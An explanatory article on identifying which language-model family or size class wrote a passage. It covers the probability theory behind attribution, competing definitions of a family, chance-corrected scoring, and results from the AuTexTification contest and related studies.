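# Attributing AI-generated text to a model family or size class

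## What it means to name a family or a size class instead of a model

Attributing AI-generated text means naming the source of a passage that a language model wrote. It differs from detection, which means deciding whether a machine wrote the passage. The answer can be as narrow as one release, such as Claude Opus 5.5, or as broad as the company behind it. A model family falls between these and usually consists of the models that one developer releases under one name, such as GPT, Claude or Llama. A size class is another broad answer, which gives only the model's approximate size. Broad answers are often right where narrow ones are wrong, though the evidence for this is much better for families than for sizes.

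### How a language model writes

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. Qwen3.8-27B, an openly downloadable model from Qwen, the model team of the Chinese company Alibaba, has a vocabulary of roughly 248,000 entries. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every entry. The software around it draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole passage *y* of *n* tokens is therefore a product:

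p(y) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × … × p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Attribution works backwards from a text to the model that probably wrote it. Given the same opening, two models assign slightly different probabilities to the next word. If model A gives "however" a 2% chance and model B gives it 1%, the appearance of "however" doubles the odds in favour of A. One such word is weak evidence, but several hundred small differences can add up to strong evidence. The user's settings make attribution somewhat harder because they change these probabilities. Temperature, for example, sharpens or flattens the distribution before the model picks each word, and Qwen recommends 1.0 when its model reasons before answering and 0.7 when it does not.

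The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Qwen3.8-27B has 27 billion of them. Training usually has two stages. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the next token across a vast body of text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training on example conversations and ratings of the model's answers then turns it into a chat model, which responds to requests. Different organisations can carry out the two stages. For example, outside researchers made Vicuna, an early open chat model, by training Meta's LLaMA further on conversations that users had shared.

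### From developer down to checkpoint

Claude shows the levels clearly. Anthropic's *Models overview* calls Claude a "family" and lists four current models: Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Anthropic is the developer and Claude is the family. Opus is a product line, a tier that persists across versions. Anthropic's API has a field for the product line, which returns "opus" for both Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5.5 is an exact model, and Haiku 5.5 is one of its siblings. Naming the developer is nearly the same as naming the family for Claude, but not for Meta's models, because Meta released both OPT and LLaMA.

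A checkpoint is more specific than an exact model: it is one fixed set of parameter values, or weights. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company never changes the weights behind a model ID such as claude-opus-5 and ships any update under a new ID. Behaviour can still shift slightly, because Anthropic may alter the safety classifiers or the sampling logic around the model. At other companies, some model names are meant to point to different weights over time. OpenAI's *Chat Latest* describes one such name, chat-latest, which points to the Instant model currently in ChatGPT and whose snapshot "will be regularly updated". OpenAI switched it to a new snapshot on 7 October 2026, so texts generated under that name in September and November can come from different weights.

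A size class is a range of parameter counts that researchers treat as one label, and it can include models from different families. *From Text to Source* (Antoun, Sagot and Seddah, 2023) sorts several dozen open models into six classes, from under 1 billion parameters to over 50 billion. Its class of 5 to 10 billion contains LLaMA 7B, BLOOM 7.1B, OPT 6.7B and Pythia 6.9B, while LLaMA 65B is in the top class with OPT 66B. Nobody can check a size label unless the developer publishes the parameter count. Qwen includes it in its model names, but Anthropic's model overview lists only prices, speeds and context windows. Haiku 5.5 starts at $0.10 per million input tokens and Opus 5.5 costs $4, which suggests that Haiku is smaller, but price is weak evidence of parameter count.

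### Where one family ends and another begins

Researchers do not agree on what a family is. Sarvazyan, González and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, defined it as a "group of models trained in the same manner", and worked with two families, BLOOM and OpenAI's GPT. It is unclear how much of the training has to match. Antoun and colleagues used family as a stand-in for pretraining data, arguing that their models otherwise differed only in small architectural details. They therefore listed LLaMA and LLaMA-v2, which Meta released within months of each other, as two families. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) treats Llama 2 and Llama 3 as members of the same family.

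The two most recent definitions differ even more. *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) counts every version of a name as one family, so GPT-3 and GPT-6 belong together. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) scores each answer by developer, by "model family" and by exact model. Its example of a family is Claude Opus, which is a product line in Anthropic's own scheme. The Claude family, as Ko and colleagues define it, is closer to Desai and colleagues' developer category.

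These choices determine which answers count as errors. If a system labels a Claude Sonnet text "Claude Opus", it has named the right family by Ko and colleagues' definition, but the right developer and the wrong family by Desai and colleagues'. If it labels a LLaMA-2 text "LLaMA", Ko and colleagues would mark the answer right and Antoun and colleagues would mark it wrong. The same answers could therefore get different family scores, and the difference is likely to be substantial because systems tend to confuse closely related models. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* tested two Llama models and two non-Llama models, and the errors were concentrated in the comparison between the two Llamas.

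The choice of test models matters as much as the definition. Ko and colleagues' definition admits every Claude model, but all their Claude texts come from the Opus line (versions 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and 5), and all their Gemini texts come from Flash models. A good score on these texts is evidence that newer Opus texts resemble older ones, but not that the system would recognise Haiku as Claude. A "family accuracy" figure is hard to interpret, and impossible to compare with another study's, without knowing which models the researchers used as members and non-members of the family.

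### Working from the text alone

In text-only attribution, the investigator has only a passage of text and cannot send prompts to the suspected model. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the alternatives, most of which need more access.

An investigator who can query the model can choose revealing prompts. LLMmap sends an application a handful of prompts and uses the replies to identify which model version it runs. TRAP uses a string of characters optimised to make the target model give a predefined answer, while other models answer differently. An investigator who has the weights can also use HuRef, which computes quantities that stay the same even if someone has reordered the weights and so can expose a disguised copy, or REEF, which compares the internal activations of two models on the same inputs. All of these methods require access to the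 model, so they can't attribute an anonymous paragraph on a website.

A watermark is different again, because the provider plants the signal in advance. In the best-known scheme, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in 2023, a pseudorandom rule marks part of the vocabulary as "green" at each step and the software raises the probability of those tokens. A verifier who knows the rule counts the green tokens in a passage. If the green share of the vocabulary is γ, then *n* tokens of ordinary text should contain about γn green ones, and the verifier measures the excess of the actual count *g*:

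z = (g − γn) / √(nγ(1 − γ))

With γ at one half, 130 green tokens out of 200 give a z of about 4.2, which ordinary text would reach less than once in 50,000 passages. Judgements of style rarely come with such a guarantee. But Ko and colleagues point out that the watermark is present only if the provider chose to embed it, and Sarvazyan and colleagues add that anyone can paraphrase the text with an unwatermarked model.

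The main attraction of text-only attribution is that it needs no cooperation from the provider. However, Liu and colleagues regard its results as probabilistic evidence rather than proof, and they list rewriting and changed sampling settings among the things that weaken that evidence.

### How to read the scores

Most of the experiments use a closed candidate list, which always includes the true source. The list in Ko and colleagues' main test has five labels: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama. In real cases the source may not be on the list, and a system that must pick one of these five will mislabel text from Qwen. Desai and colleagues gave their models no list, which makes the task harder and more realistic.

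The accuracy of random guessing depends on the number of labels. If the labels are equally common, it is one divided by that number: 50% for Sarvazyan and colleagues' two families, 20% for Ko and colleagues' five, and about 8% for Antoun and colleagues' twelve labels (eleven families and human text). An accuracy of 60% would be slightly better than guessing with two labels and about seven times better with twelve, so comparing accuracies across lists of different lengths requires a correction for chance.

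Accuracy also misleads when some labels are more common than others. Antoun and colleagues' size test has 12,400 texts, of which 3,000 come from models of 5 to 10 billion parameters and only 800 from models above 50 billion. A program that answered "5 to 10 billion" every time would be right 24% of the time without looking at a single word. Precision and recall expose this. Precision is the share of a system's uses of a label that are correct. Recall is the share of the texts truly belonging to that label that the system finds. The F1 score combines them:

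F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores of all the labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. The lazy program has a precision of 24% and a recall of 100% on its one label, which gives an F1 of 39%. It scores zero on the other five labels, so its macro-F1 is 6.5%. Antoun and colleagues chose F1 because their data were unbalanced. Ko and colleagues report both accuracy and macro-F1, and the two barely differ because their benchmark has the same number of texts from each family.

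Results on a balanced benchmark can mislead because precision depends on how common the label is. Suppose a system correctly identifies 90% of Claude texts and mislabels 5% of other texts as Claude. If Claude wrote 20% of the texts, about 82% of the system's "Claude" verdicts are right. On a forum where Claude wrote 1% of the texts, only about 15% are right. For anyone acting on a single verdict, precision matters more than the headline accuracy.

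### What a coarse answer is good for

Sarvazyan and colleagues proposed naming a model's family and size class separately because, in 2023, there were already more than a hundred good open models, too many to tell apart one by one. Naming ten families and six size classes separately takes sixteen labels, whereas naming every combination would take sixty.

The most obvious use is tracing misuse. If someone floods a site with propaganda and the texts look like Claude's, the moderators know to contact Anthropic, which may be able to find and close the account. The exact version hardly matters for that. Sarvazyan and colleagues also mention checking that people respect regulations and licences, and keeping future models' training text clean.

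A family label can also help detect distillation, in which one model (the student) is trained on the outputs of another (the teacher). A student may pick up its teacher's habits, so if a system keeps attributing the student's texts to another family, the teacher may belong to that family. The label would then be incorrect, but it would still be evidence of how the student was trained. Desai and colleagues note that Anthropic has reported distillation attacks on Claude by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

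Researchers can estimate how much of a website's machine-written text comes from each developer without being certain about any one page. If they know the system's error rates, they can correct the totals for them. This correction works only if the same error rates hold on that website, which is not a safe assumption.

Even a correct attribution to a specific checkpoint does not identify the user or the account. Only whoever ran the model might have a record of that, and this may not be the developer, since customers can also use Claude through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. With an open model, it may be impossible to trace the user. Anyone can download Qwen3.8-27B from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and run it on their own hardware, and Alibaba would then have no log of the request.

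## Why a coarser answer can be easier to get right

### Adding up the probabilities

Suppose an investigator has four candidates for the source of a passage: models A1 and A2 from one family, and B1 and B2 from another. After studying the text, the investigator puts the probabilities at 35% for A1, 30% for A2, 20% for B1 and 15% for B2. The best guess at the exact model is A1, which has a 35% chance of being right. On the same evidence, the best guess at the family is A, which has a 65% chance because it is right whether A1 or A2 wrote the passage.

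In general, the probability of a family F is the sum of the probabilities of its members:

P(F | text) = Σ P(m | text), over all models m in F

A family's probability is the sum of its members' probabilities, none of which can be negative, so a family is at least as probable as any one of its members. The most probable family is therefore at least as probable as the most probable exact model.

However, the most likely model may not belong to the most likely family. Suppose models A1, A2 and A3 in family A each have a probability of 20%, and model B, the only one in its family, has 40%. B is the most likely model, but family A has a total probability of 60%. To choose the most likely family, an investigator has to add up the probabilities within each family first. Picking the most likely model and looking up its family would give the right answer only 40% of the time.

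This example also shows that a family can be the more likely source just because it has more models. If the four models were equally common, family A started at 75% and B at 25%. The passage raised B to 40% and lowered A to 60%, so it is evidence for B even though A is still more likely. Had the investigator started with even odds between the two families, the same passage would have put B ahead, at 67%. Starting probabilities therefore need some thought, because a developer that releases ten near-identical models doesn't necessarily produce ten times as much text on the web.

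### What a coarse answer costs

A family label says less than an exact name. If M is the true source, Y is the exact label that a system gives and g(Y) is the family of that label, then

I(M; g(Y)) ≤ I(M; Y)

where I is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. This is a case of the data-processing inequality: no processing of a label can add information about the source. The inequality holds even if the system often gets the exact model wrong. Adding up probabilities, as above, can produce a better family answer than looking up the family of the top-ranked model, but that answer still can't contain more information than the full set of probabilities.

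Identifying one of 34 equally likely models requires log₂ 34, or about 5.1, bits of information, while identifying one of 11 equally likely developers requires log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits. The difference of 1.6 bits is roughly the uncertainty that remains among three equally likely models.

The coarse question is easier for the same reason. For a system to name one of K equally likely sources with an error rate of e, the text has to supply at least this much information:

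log₂ K − h(e) − e log₂(K − 1), where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

At an error rate of 10%, identifying which of the 34 models wrote a passage takes about 4.1 bits of information, while identifying which of the 11 developers made the model takes about 2.7. A short or bland passage might well supply 2.7 bits but not 4.1.

Part of the higher accuracy on coarse labels is just luck. The usual correction for chance is

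corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

which gives 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers. An accuracy of 60% becomes 20% with two equally common labels and 56% with twelve. In the example with two models per family, the exact guess falls from 35% to 13% and the family guess from 65% to 30%, so the family answer keeps its lead.

The correction accounts for the number of labels but not for how similar they are. Two very similar labels can be harder to tell apart than twenty dissimilar ones.

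### How much text it takes

How fast the evidence from successive tokens builds up depends on how different the candidates are. Imagine two sources that draw every token independently, one with probabilities p and the other with probabilities q. The best possible test multiplies the ratios p/q for all the tokens and checks whether the product is above or below one. If the two sources are equally likely, the error of this test after *n* tokens falls roughly as

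error ≈ exp(−nC), where C = −min ln Σ p(x)ˢ q(x)¹⁻ˢ

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and the minimum is over s between 0 and 1. C, the Chernoff information, is zero when the sources are identical and grows as they diverge.

Getting the error down to 1% takes *n* = ln(100)/C tokens, or about 4.6/C, where C measures how far apart two models are. If C is 0.02, that is about 230 tokens, a long paragraph. If C is 0.005, it is about 920 tokens, more than a page. The formula somewhat overstates the error at a given length, but the proportion holds. If C is a quarter as large for two models in the same family as for two from different families, it takes four times as much text to tell them apart. A passage of 300 tokens could therefore be long enough to identify the family but too short to identify the model within it.

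### A test with a guarantee

Real language models don't draw their tokens independently, since every choice depends on the text before it. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* proves that errors still fall exponentially with length, provided the candidates differ enough. Its test takes two sets of models, for example those that a company allows and those that it forbids. For each model it computes the average surprise of the text:

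ℓ = −(1/N) Σ ln p(yₙ | prompt, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Here N is the number of tokens. The test then selects the set containing the model with the lowest surprisal, ℓ.

The guarantee rests on two assumptions. First, each model gives every possible token a probability of either zero or at least some small minimum. Second, the next-token probabilities of any model in one set differ from those of any model in the other by at least a fixed average amount along the text. The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average log-ratio between the probabilities of the true source and those of a rival. An appendix replaces the first assumption by capping how much any single token can count, and then requires a minimum gap ε between the capped scores. With the cap that it uses as an illustration, the bound is

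error ≤ k × exp(−Nε² / 95.4)

where k is the number of models in the opposing set. If ε is 1, meaning that the rivals give the text's tokens about 2.7 times less probability on average, 440 tokens guarantee an error of at most 1% against one rival. Ten rivals raise this to 660 tokens.

The second assumption explains why a question about family can be easier. If one set contains all the Llama models and the other contains every other model, the gap only has to exist between the two sets, so it doesn't matter how similar the Llamas are to each other. If the investigator wants to know which Llama wrote the text, the text has to be long enough to distinguish the two most similar Llamas.

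These guarantees are very conservative. When two sources are close, their KL divergence is about four times their Chernoff information, so a C of 0.02 corresponds to a KL divergence of about 0.08. The bound would then require about 69,000 tokens, while the idealised calculation required 230. The paper also proves that, for sources that draw tokens independently, the two error rates of any test must add up to at least ½ exp(−N × KL). At a KL divergence of 0.08, any test would therefore need at least about 40 tokens to get both error rates down to 1%.

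In practice the test did well on short texts. Llama 2 (7B), Llama 3 (8B), Falcon (7B) and Qwen (32B) each generated 300-token continuations of news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs. Each model was treated in turn as the suspected source and tested against the other three.

| Suspect | News texts missed | Wikipedia texts missed | Other models' news texts wrongly credited to it | Other models' Wikipedia texts wrongly credited to it |
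|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| Llama 3 | 14% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Falcon | 0% | 4% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |

The paper attributes Llama 3's misses to its similarity to Llama 2, but the error rates suggest that this is only part of the explanation. The test assigns each text to one of four models, so every Llama 3 text it misses counts as a false positive for another model. On the news articles, those false positives fell equally on Llama 2 and Falcon. If each model supplied the same number of texts, about half of the missed Llama 3 articles were attributed to Falcon, which is not a Llama model. Merging the two Llamas into one label would correct only the other half, raising overall accuracy from 96.5% to about 98%. If similarity were the full explanation, we would also expect the test to miss some Llama 2 texts, but it missed none.

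The test is hard to use on an anonymous paragraph because it requires the prompt, which the investigator usually doesn't have, and every candidate's probability for every token. Anyone can compute these probabilities for an open model, but Anthropic's API doesn't return them. An investigator could estimate them by asking Claude for the next word repeatedly at each position, but taking 1,000 samples at each of 300 positions would require 300,000 samples for one candidate. Even that may not be enough. In the paper's related experiment on separating model-written from human text, using estimates from 1,000 samples per position instead of exact probabilities cut the share of Qwen's Wikipedia-style texts that the test caught from 52% to 24%, with false alarms held to 1%.

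### Why siblings write alike

Models in the same family probably write alike partly because they learned from much of the same text. A base model imitates its pretraining data, including any oddities that the developer's cleaning left behind. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, had six base models from different families continue the openings of web pages, then trained a simple classifier to identify the source model from token counts. The string "XXXX", which often masks phone numbers and e-mail addresses, was among the classifier's most useful clues for Sarashina2, a Japanese model. One clue for Qwen2 was a fragment of a Chinese character, and one for Mistral was the hash signs that mark headings. Models in the same family that share a cleaned dataset are likely to share such patterns.

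A shared tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, also helps, because when two siblings have the same vocabulary, each token they generate comes from the same set. Not all siblings share a tokenizer. Meta replaced Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens with one of about 128,000 for Llama 3.

Post-training probably influences the style of chat models the most. Developers have good reason to reuse example conversations, rater instructions and standards for a good answer from one release to the next. They publish little about this, so we can't easily tell how much of the likeness between a developer's models it explains.

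*Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) compared 1,018 models by the probabilities they gave to the same texts and found that similar models cluster together. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) used the same method to measure the distances between models in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*. They estimated the KL divergence between two models as half the variance, across 10,000 texts, of the difference between the models' log-probabilities. The median divergence was 2.2 bits per byte for random pairs, 0.95 for pairs of the same model type and 0.40 for a base model and its fine-tuned version.

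"Model type" here is narrower than family, since it separates Llama 2 from Llama 3. The distances also vary a great deal: the mean for pairs of the same type was 2.8, higher than the median for random pairs, so some of those pairs must be very far apart. The texts came from the Pile, a public training dataset, so the figures describe how models process text they did not generate. They are more useful for ranking kinds of difference than for estimating how many tokens an investigator needs.

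Models in some families also write more alike than models in others. *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (2024) compared models' writing on features such as how often they use each part of speech. It found distinct patterns within and between families, with LLaMA models particularly uniform across sizes. That uniformity makes the family easier to recognise but the size harder to guess.

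### Models trained on identical data still differ

Models that share training can still be told apart. Suzuki and colleagues trained their own base models so they could remove one difference at a time. They trained models of 0.5, 1 and 3 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. Other models had 1 billion parameters and differed only in a training setting, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Some differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting parameters and the order of the data. For each comparison, the researchers trained a neural classifier on a million texts per model.

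| What differed between the models | Number of models | Chance | Accuracy | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family (public models of about 7 billion parameters) | 6 | 16.7% | 85.0% | 82% |
| Size | 3 | 33.3% | 55.6% | 33% |
| Learning rate | 3 | 33.3% | 49.4% | 24% |
| Random seed | 3 | 33.3% | 46.1% | 19% |
| Starting parameters only | 3 | 33.3% | 39.9% | 10% |

Every score is above chance, even where the models differ only in their random starting point. But the classifier was far better at separating families than at separating models trained on the same data. The public families also differ in architecture and training settings, so the gap can't be attributed to training data alone.

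Real sibling models probably fall in between. They usually differ in more than a seed, because developers change the data and the post-training between releases. But the seed's effect shrinks with longer training. When Suzuki and colleagues continued training to a trillion tokens, models with different starting parameters or a different data order became harder to tell apart. Commercial models are trained for much longer than that.

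Small later changes to a model can also leave traces. The same researchers fine-tuned copies of one base model on the same instructions in different orders, and the classifier identified the right copy 40.3% of the time, against a chance level of 33.3%. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) detected differences between adaptations of a single base model made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones alone. Closely related models are thus often distinguishable in principle, but an investigator who has only one passage, and not a million examples from each model, may not be able to distinguish them. Access to the models may not solve the problem. Liu and colleagues note that methods that compare models' internal responses can also struggle with closely related models that have similar architectures.

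### The list of exact models keeps growing

A system that identifies exact models can name only the models on its list. Sarvazyan and colleagues already found the list too long in 2023, and a map of 1,018 models appeared less than two years later. Those models form more than half a million pairs, many of which consist of a base model and a lightly modified version of it.

To add a new model to a trained classifier, someone has to collect texts from the model and retrain the classifier. Suzuki and colleagues found that accuracy rose only with the logarithm of the number of examples, so each further gain needs several times as much text as the last. The training-free test needs no examples, but someone has to run every passage through every candidate. Having more rivals is a minor problem in itself, since going from one to ten adds only 220 tokens to the guarantee in the earlier example. The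 bigger problem is that each new release is likely to be closer to some existing model than the previous candidates were to each other.

A list of model families changes more slowly than a list of exact models. When Anthropic releases another Opus, the label "Claude" already exists. An exact-model system that wasn't trained on the new release will always name the wrong model, but a family-level system can still be right if the new version writes enough like the old ones.

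### Grouping helps only if the errors stay inside the groups

Suppose a system names exact models and someone then converts its answers into groups. The accuracy becomes

group accuracy = exact accuracy + (1 − exact accuracy) × w

where w is the share of wrong answers that still land in the right group. Take a system that picks the right one of 34 models half the time. If 80% of its errors are confusions between models from the same developer, it names the right developer 90% of the time. But suppose the errors are spread evenly over the other 33 models and each developer has about three models on the list. Then w is only 6%, and the system names the right developer 53% of the time. After the correction for chance, that is 48%, the same as its score on exact models. The grouping has achieved nothing.

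For families, a high w is plausible. Models in the same family share data and tendencies, and they are generally more similar to each other than to models from other families, so a system that picks the wrong model will often still pick one from the right family. It won't always, as the Llama 3 texts attributed to Falcon show.

Unlike families, size classes separate related models and group unrelated ones together. A system that confuses LLaMA 7B with LLaMA 65B has the right family but the wrong size. Grouping by size would help a great deal only if systems mostly confused unrelated models of similar size, and the distances that Kishino and colleagues measured make that doubtful. Within Pythia, a family of open models in many sizes, the median distance between models of different sizes was 0.48 bits per byte, far below the 2.2 for random pairs. The distance does grow with the difference in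 size. The Pythia model with 410 million parameters was 0.28 from the one with 1 billion and 1.7 from the one with 6.9 billion. A system might therefore tell very small models from very large ones within a family and still fail to place an unfamiliar model in the right size class.

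## Early experiments that scored family and size separately, 2023 to 2024

Grouping models by family or size helps only if a system mostly confuses models with others in the same group. Two studies from 2023 and 2024 tested this for families and for sizes on the same collections of text. They used older models, including GPT-2, GPT-3, BLOOM and the first two generations of LLaMA, and nearly all of the models were base models. Their scores are therefore a poor guide to current chat models, but the pattern of errors is still informative.

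### Six models in the AuTexTification contest

AuTexTification was a 2023 contest on machine-generated text in English and Spanish. To build the data, the organisers took human texts of five kinds (tweets, reviews, news, legal documents and how-to articles), gave the opening of each to a language model and kept the continuation (Sarvazyan, González and colleagues, 2023, *Overview of AuTexTification at IberLEF 2023*). Three of the models came from BLOOM, an open multilingual family, and had 1.7, 3 and 7.1 billion parameters. The other three were OpenAI's GPT-3 models babbage, curie and text-davinci-003, which the organisers list at 1, 6.7 and 175 billion.

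The organisers capped the continuations at 20 tokens for tweets, 70 for reviews and 100 for everything else, and used the same sampling settings throughout. The dataset had about 28,000 texts in each language, four-fifths of them for training. In one part of the contest, teams had to identify which of the six models had written each text. The labels were anonymous, so teams could not build knowledge of the families into their systems.

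The best macro-F1 was 62.5% in English and 65.4% in Spanish, against 16.7% for guessing. Both winning systems combined five classifiers, but this added little in English, where a single DeBERTa classifier scored 60.4%. (DeBERTa is a small language model that researchers often train further to sort texts into categories.) Tweets, the shortest texts, were by far the hardest, with scores below 50%.

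The organisers also published a table of the errors. Each cell is the median, over all the submitted systems, of the number of texts by one model that a system attributed to another. These are the English figures:

| True source | BLOOM 1.7B | BLOOM 3B | BLOOM 7.1B | babbage | curie | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM 1.7B | 529 | 248 | 67 | 6 | 12 | 9 |
| BLOOM 3B | 90 | 423 | 280 | 6 | 16 | 29 |
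| BLOOM 7.1B | 46 | 250 | 553 | 18 | 49 | 46 |
| babbage | 6 | 14 | 62 | 404 | 334 | 89 |
| curie | 6 | 11 | 56 | 337 | 426 | 118 |
| text-davinci-003 | 2 | 7 | 31 | 24 | 72 | 864 |

Adding up the cells shows that about 58% of the texts were attributed to the right model and 93% to the right family. About 84% of the wrong answers were in the right family. If the errors had been spread evenly across the other five models, that share would have been 40%. The Spanish figures are nearly the same, at 60% for the model and 94% for the family.

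Grouping the same answers by size raises the share of correct answers only from 58% to 60%, if BLOOM 1.7B and babbage form one size class, BLOOM 7.1B and curie form another, and the remaining two models each have a class to themselves. Only 5% of the errors were between unrelated models in the same size class, compared with about 15% if the errors had been spread evenly.

### Family and size as separate questions

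One of the organisers then trained separate classifiers for model family and size. The master's thesis *Machine-Generated Text Detection and Attribution* (Sarvazyan, 2023) reports the results. All the texts were machine-written and came from the same contest.

The family test used all six models, but the size test used only four. Its "1B" class contained babbage and BLOOM 1.7B, and its "7B" class contained curie and BLOOM 7.1B. Sarvazyan left out BLOOM 3B and text-davinci-003 because neither had a counterpart of similar size in the other family. This was sensible, because a 175B class would have contained only text-davinci-003, and a classifier could have ruled out that class for every BLOOM text just by recognising BLOOM. Recognising the family doesn't reveal the size when both classes contain both families.

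Sarvazyan trained three kinds of classifier. The first used a model made for the language of the text, DeBERTa for English and MarIA for Spanish. The second used the multilingual XLM-RoBERTa, and the third used the smallest BLOOM model, which has 560 million parameters. The scores are macro-F1, and guessing would give about 50% for either family or size.

| Classifier | Language | Family | Size |
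|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | English | 94.3% | 68.5% |
| MarIA | Spanish | 95.0% | 71.4% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | English | 94.0% | 32.6% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | Spanish | 95.3% | 32.9% |
| BLOOM 560M | English | 90.9% | 58.5% |
| BLOOM 560M | Spanish | 91.9% | 58.7% |

Training failed for the XLM-RoBERTa size classifier, which labeled every text "1B", so its scores are not evidence about size. The other size classifiers scored above chance but far below the family classifiers.

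Correcting for chance sharpens the contrast. DeBERTa's score on the six exact models drops from 60.4% to about 52%, and its corrected scores for family and size are 89% and 37%. By this measure, the classifier did better at distinguishing two families than six exact models, but worse at distinguishing two sizes. The comparison slightly understates performance on size, because the six-way test included text-davinci-003, the easiest model to recognise, and the size test did not.

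The thesis calls size "the crux of the problem", and in a later conference talk Sarvazyan and colleagues attributed the difficulty of naming exact models to size. That goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Most errors are confusions between siblings, but the BLOOM siblings in this dataset differ mainly in size, so saying that size is hard to identify only restates that siblings are hard to tell apart.

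The contest's error table also suggests that the difficulty depends heavily on which sibling models are compared. When the systems attributed a text by BLOOM 1.7B or BLOOM 7.1B to one of those two models, they were right about 91% of the time. For babbage and curie the figure was 55%, barely better than chance, even though curie is nearly seven times as large as babbage and BLOOM 7.1B is only about four times as large as BLOOM 1.7B. The BLOOM figure is inflated because the systems attributed many doubtful texts to BLOOM 3B instead, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. A size score of about 70% may therefore be the average of one fairly easy pair and one very hard pair.

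Text-davinci-003 was much larger than the other models in its family, but OpenAI had also trained it to follow instructions, so its distinctive style can't be attributed to size alone. It also fits poorly with the thesis's definition of a family, which requires models to share the same architecture, data and training method.

The family scores also came from a choice between only BLOOM and GPT-3, so any consistent difference between the two was enough to identify the right one. A high score of 94% is good evidence that text from BLOOM and GPT-3 differed in 2023, but weak evidence that model families in general are recognisable.

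### Detectors that meet an unfamiliar family or size

Sarvazyan ran a parallel experiment on detection, training a classifier to separate human text from the text of one group of models and then testing it on text from another group. The results again suggest that family matters more than size.

In English, a DeBERTa detector trained on BLOOM texts scored 95.0% on new BLOOM texts and 78.4% on GPT texts. A detector trained on GPT texts dropped less, from 88.9% on GPT texts to 85.3% on BLOOM texts. In Spanish, the MarIA detectors scored about 29 points lower on the other family's texts, whichever family they were trained on.

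Changing the size usually lowered scores much less. A DeBERTa detector trained on the 1B class scored 93.2% on that class, 91.4% on the 7B class and 90.7% on text-davinci-003. The main exception was a detector trained on text-davinci-003 alone, which scored 92.1% on that model and 72.6% on the 1B class.

The design favours generalisation across sizes. The 1B and 7B classes each include both BLOOM and GPT, so a detector trained on one class and tested on the other had already been trained on both families. The detector that did badly was trained on text-davinci-003, with no BLOOM text. The safest reading is that a detector can handle a new size if it was trained on the same family.

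Antoun and colleagues tested detectors on a much wider range of model sizes and found that larger models were generally harder to detect, especially for detectors trained on text from smaller ones. Training on text from models of similar size improved detection of the largest models but worsened it for small ones. The researchers suspected that better models are harder to detect because they write more like people. If so, the detectors were partly responding to writing quality, which rises with size but also depends on many other things.

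### Forty-three open models and human text

The same study was a harder test of attribution because it had eleven families instead of two. Antoun and colleagues gave each model the first ten words of documents from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and had it continue the text for up to 256 tokens. They removed texts that were very short or repetitive, or that contained apologies or phrases such as "As an AI language model". They also excluded four small models that produced too few usable texts. The results for identifying the exact model cover 43 models and human writing, with 800 training texts and 200 test texts from each source.

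The sampling settings may have made the task harder. The models could sample only from the ten most probable tokens at each step, and the software searched for continuations with a high overall probability. This would remove many of the rare words and odd strings that can help identify a model.

Antoun and colleagues trained separate DeBERTa classifiers to identify the exact model, family and size class of a text's source. They ran each experiment with five random seeds and averaged the results. The table adds the chance levels and the correction for chance.

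| Question | Labels | Training texts per label | F1 | Even guessing | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model | 44 | 800 | 17.7% | 2.3% | 16% |
| Family | 12 | 1,600 | 37% | 8.3% | 31% |
| Size class | 6 | 3,200 to 12,000 | 38% | 16.7% | 26% |

Much of the apparent gain from predicting family or size class instead of the exact model comes from having fewer labels. On the raw scores, both coarse questions look about twice as easy as the exact one, with gains of 19 points for family and 20 for size. After correcting for the number of labels, the gains shrink to about 15 points for family and 10 for size. Family is then easier to identify than size, but by a much smaller margin than in the two-family test.

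The correction is only approximate because these are F1 scores and the formula is for accuracy. The family and size classifiers also had more training texts per label than the exact-model classifier, which may explain some of their advantage. More data would probably have raised all three scores. The two-family test had about 11,000 training texts per family, roughly seven times as many as this experiment. Suzuki and colleagues later reached 85% on six families with a million texts per model.

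### Which models the classifier confused

The largest confusions between exact models were mostly between models of the same family, and within a family they tended to be between models close in size. The same pattern appears in the contest data, where systems mistook BLOOM 1.7B for BLOOM 3B nearly four times as often as for BLOOM 7.1B. Similarly, the distances that Kishino and colleagues measured between Pythia models increased with the difference in size.

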